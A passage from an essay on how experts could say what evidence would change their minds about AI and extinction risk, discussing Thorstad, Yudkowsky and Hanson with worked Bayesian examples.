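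He may be right about how far they would overreact. Suppose you think the risk of some disaster is about 1 in 10,000, and you could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. An expert tells you it is 1 in 100. If the expert could also easily be wrong by a factor of ten, your estimate should move halfway, measured in powers of ten, to 1 in 1,000. If the expert could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand, it should move only a tenth of the way, to about 1 in 6,300. Most people would probably guess that an expert has the smaller margin of error.

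Consulting more experts would average out the noise, but not a bias they all share. Thorstad suspects such a bias among *effective altruists*, members of a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. He says he has seen their views about what will kill everybody shift together by orders of magnitude.

Pierson and Gibert objected that if there is a bias, he could help correct it by arguing against it. He agreed and said he does, but only against arguments that have appeared in serious academic work. He wrote about the singularity hypothesis, the idea that AI will improve itself faster and faster until it is far more intelligent than people, because the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Chalmers had defended it in print. He doesn't reply to forum posts or to Yudkowsky. The longest defence he could find of the claim that AGI would end the dangerous period was a forum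 comment of one or two paragraphs, and he said that replying to it would be "fighting speculation with speculation".

The interviewers also pointed out that these ideas affect how people spend billions of dollars, so philosophers should examine them wherever they appear. Thorstad agreed that someone should, and he does some of this on his blog. He thinks researchers should work out what is true among themselves before they tell the public, because people trust academics to have done the research.

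This is a respectable rule, but Thorstad's own experience shows a weakness in it. He wrote a paper criticising arguments that AI systems will tend to seek power, some of which researchers had presented at a leading conference. Two journals in a row rejected it. He read out comments from one editor, who worried that even a critical paper might lend the arguments legitimacy. If editors think a whole subject is unserious, good arguments about it will also have trouble getting into journals, and anyone waiting for them to appear there may wait a long time. Thorstad would answer that many of the people who hold these views publish in top journals every year, so they could at least try.

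People who believe the risks are high also decline to answer. Thorstad says that when he presses effective altruists for a detailed argument that a pandemic could cause extinction, they tell him it is an *information hazard*, meaning that publishing it might help someone cause one. He asked a senior member of the movement why they didn't tell the CIA, and got no response. Refusing to publish instructions for a deadly virus is obviously right, but someone with such an argument could show it to a few trusted experts who doubt the risk, and those experts could then say publicly whether it changed their minds.

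When asked for a number, though, Thorstad has said his would be a couple of orders of magnitude below Toby Ord's estimate of one in six, so perhaps 1 in 600. He reasoned that people can name only one mammal species that a pandemic drove extinct, a rat on a single island, and that humans are far more numerous and spread out.

Thorstad also said the disagreement is entirely about priors. After an hour's conversation, he and the effective altruists usually agree there isn't much evidence either way. They find the claims plausible, he finds them crazy, and neither has further reasons to give. But two people with different priors can still compare what evidence each would need. To get from 1 in 600 to 1 in 6, Thorstad would need findings with a combined likelihood ratio of about 120. He could use Good's device of imaginary results and describe a series of discoveries that would leave him undecided.

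Thorstad came close to naming a condition when his interviewers raised another objection. They said that in 1750 a prediction that people would go to the moon would have sounded extraordinary and had little evidence behind it, so perhaps it is worth searching a haystack of wild claims for the few that are true. Thorstad replied that this depends on how likely you are to recognise a needle when you find one, and how likely you are to mistake hay for a needle.

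If one wild claim in a thousand is true, and the people who investigate them accept 90% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones, fewer than 2% of the claims they accept will be true. If they accepted only one false claim in 2,000, 64% would be true. Evidence about how often such people have been right should therefore change Thorstad's mind. He thinks their record is poor, and mentions Yudkowsky's early warnings about self-replicating nanobots. Pierson thought that effective altruists deserved credit for worrying about pandemics before COVID, but Thorstad replied that they had warned of pandemics that could end humanity, which COVID didn't do. Thorstad and Pierson could settle part of this by agreeing now on which warnings to count.

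### Evidence that would come too late

An expert might also decline because the evidence would arrive too late to act on. Yudkowsky complained that leading AI scientists had named conditions with this problem. According to him, they would believe AGI was near when they could see how to build it with their current tools, when their own work stopped feeling difficult, or when an AI seemed impressively smart in conversation. He thought none of these would happen until AGI was about to arrive or already had.

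Some years later, a reader commented that ChatGPT already seemed pretty smart in conversation, so at least one of the conditions could be met earlier than Yudkowsky assumed. The conditions also fail Tetlock's clairvoyance test, because they describe how a researcher would feel.

If the decisive evidence will come too late, you may have to act without it, but you can still name weaker evidence that would come sooner. Another reader suggested asking AI researchers how much warning their chosen sign would give. A sign that many experts had agreed on beforehand would also work like a fire alarm, which Yudkowsky thinks makes it acceptable for people to leave when they are afraid of looking foolish. He describes a 1968 experiment in which smoke drifted into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who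 ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time. AI experts who had all said in advance what would worry them would find it easier to say that they were worried.

The economist Robin Hanson shows that someone who thinks AI is a long way off can name evidence that would change their mind. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, he said that human-level AI was probably at least a century away and that it was too early for most work on its risks. He expected progress to come in many small steps, not a few big jumps, so people would see problems coming.

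He explained why lumpiness matters. If AI arrived all at once, at a random moment, after an average wait of two centuries, there would be a 0.5% chance of it arriving next year, and somebody should prepare now. If it needed thousands of small steps and we had taken only half of them, the chance would be close to zero.

The interviewers asked what evidence would change his views. Hanson listed several things:

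- Better data on how lumpy progress in AI has been. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, looked like a sudden jump when people plotted progress against time, but not when they plotted it against computing power.
- Experiments that vary a system's architecture, meaning its overall design, separately from the effort that goes into it. If a better architecture improves performance by 10%, it doesn't change much. If it improves it by a factor of 10 or 100, one team could suddenly pull far ahead of everybody else.
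- A large difference in structure between human brains and those of other primates. Hanson thinks that humans pulled ahead through modest improvements that let them learn from each other.
- A break in the trend of automation. He had studied ratings of how automated some 800 kinds of American job were, and found that what made a job easy to automate had hardly changed in twenty years.

Other people could collect all of this evidence, and for the architecture experiments he said roughly how large a result would matter. He didn't say how sure he was or how much each finding would change his view. He conceded that the jobs data would only show the effects AI was already having, so they wouldn't give early warning of a rare disaster.

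A bigger gap is that his list is mostly about lumpiness, or whether progress comes in large jumps. AI has improved enormously since 2019, and a good deal of that came from making similar systems bigger. Someone could agree with Hanson that this happened in fairly small steps and still conclude that human-level AI was much less than a century away. His interviewers could have asked whether smooth but very fast progress would change his mind.

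Hanson shared Thorstad's worry about how the public hears warnings. He compared people who warn about AI to space enthusiasts who have been announcing for fifty years that it is time to colonise space, so that nobody will listen when it really is. But he thought an expert could avoid this by saying that a pipe in a power station *could* break, not that it *will*. Thorstad could similarly give a range and say that most of it is guesswork, though some of his listeners would still remember only the number.

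### What a listener should infer

Suppose you are 50% sure of some claim, and an expert endorses it. You think experts endorse 80% of true claims of this kind and 20% of false ones, so you become 80% sure. Then you ask what would change the expert's mind, and the expert says "nothing".

If you conclude that the expert would have endorsed the claim whether or not it was true, the endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 1, and your probability for the claim should return to 50%, but no lower. Usually you can't be certain that the expert ignores evidence. If you think there is an even chance of it, and that an expert who ignores evidence endorses half of all claims, your probability should be 65%.

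Declining to name conditions may affect how much to trust an expert's word, but it does not make the expert's arguments any weaker. Anyone can check Thorstad's arithmetic on extinction risk without knowing what would change his mind about AI.

A refusal can be slight evidence against the claim if people with weak cases refuse more often, as Isch and colleagues suspect. Suppose 60% of scientists with a false theory would turn down an adversarial collaboration, and 40% of those with a true one. If you were 50% sure of the theory, a refusal should lower your confidence to 40%. But if the scientist was busy or loathed the other team, the two percentages would be closer together, and your confidence should fall less.

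Losing trust in an expert can still matter a lot to someone who relied on that expert to rule something out. Yudkowsky concluded from the panel's silence that nobody knew when AGI would arrive, not that it was near. Someone who had put the chance of AGI within ten years at 2% only because the panel sounded so sure, and would otherwise have said 15%, should go back to 15%.

People who refuse to name conditions differ from those who seem to agree. Thorstad says openly that he won't forecast and explains why, so his listeners know how little he has committed himself to. The senators learned less from Kennedy's promise to follow the data on vaccines, although it sounded better.

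An honest "I don't know" is sometimes the best answer, since people are often bad at predicting what will change their minds. The person asking can help by suggesting a specific result, because somebody who can't think of a condition can usually say whether that result would make them more confident, less confident or neither. Yudkowsky could have asked the quiet panellists, "If a robot empties a dishwasher next year, will you think AGI is any closer?"
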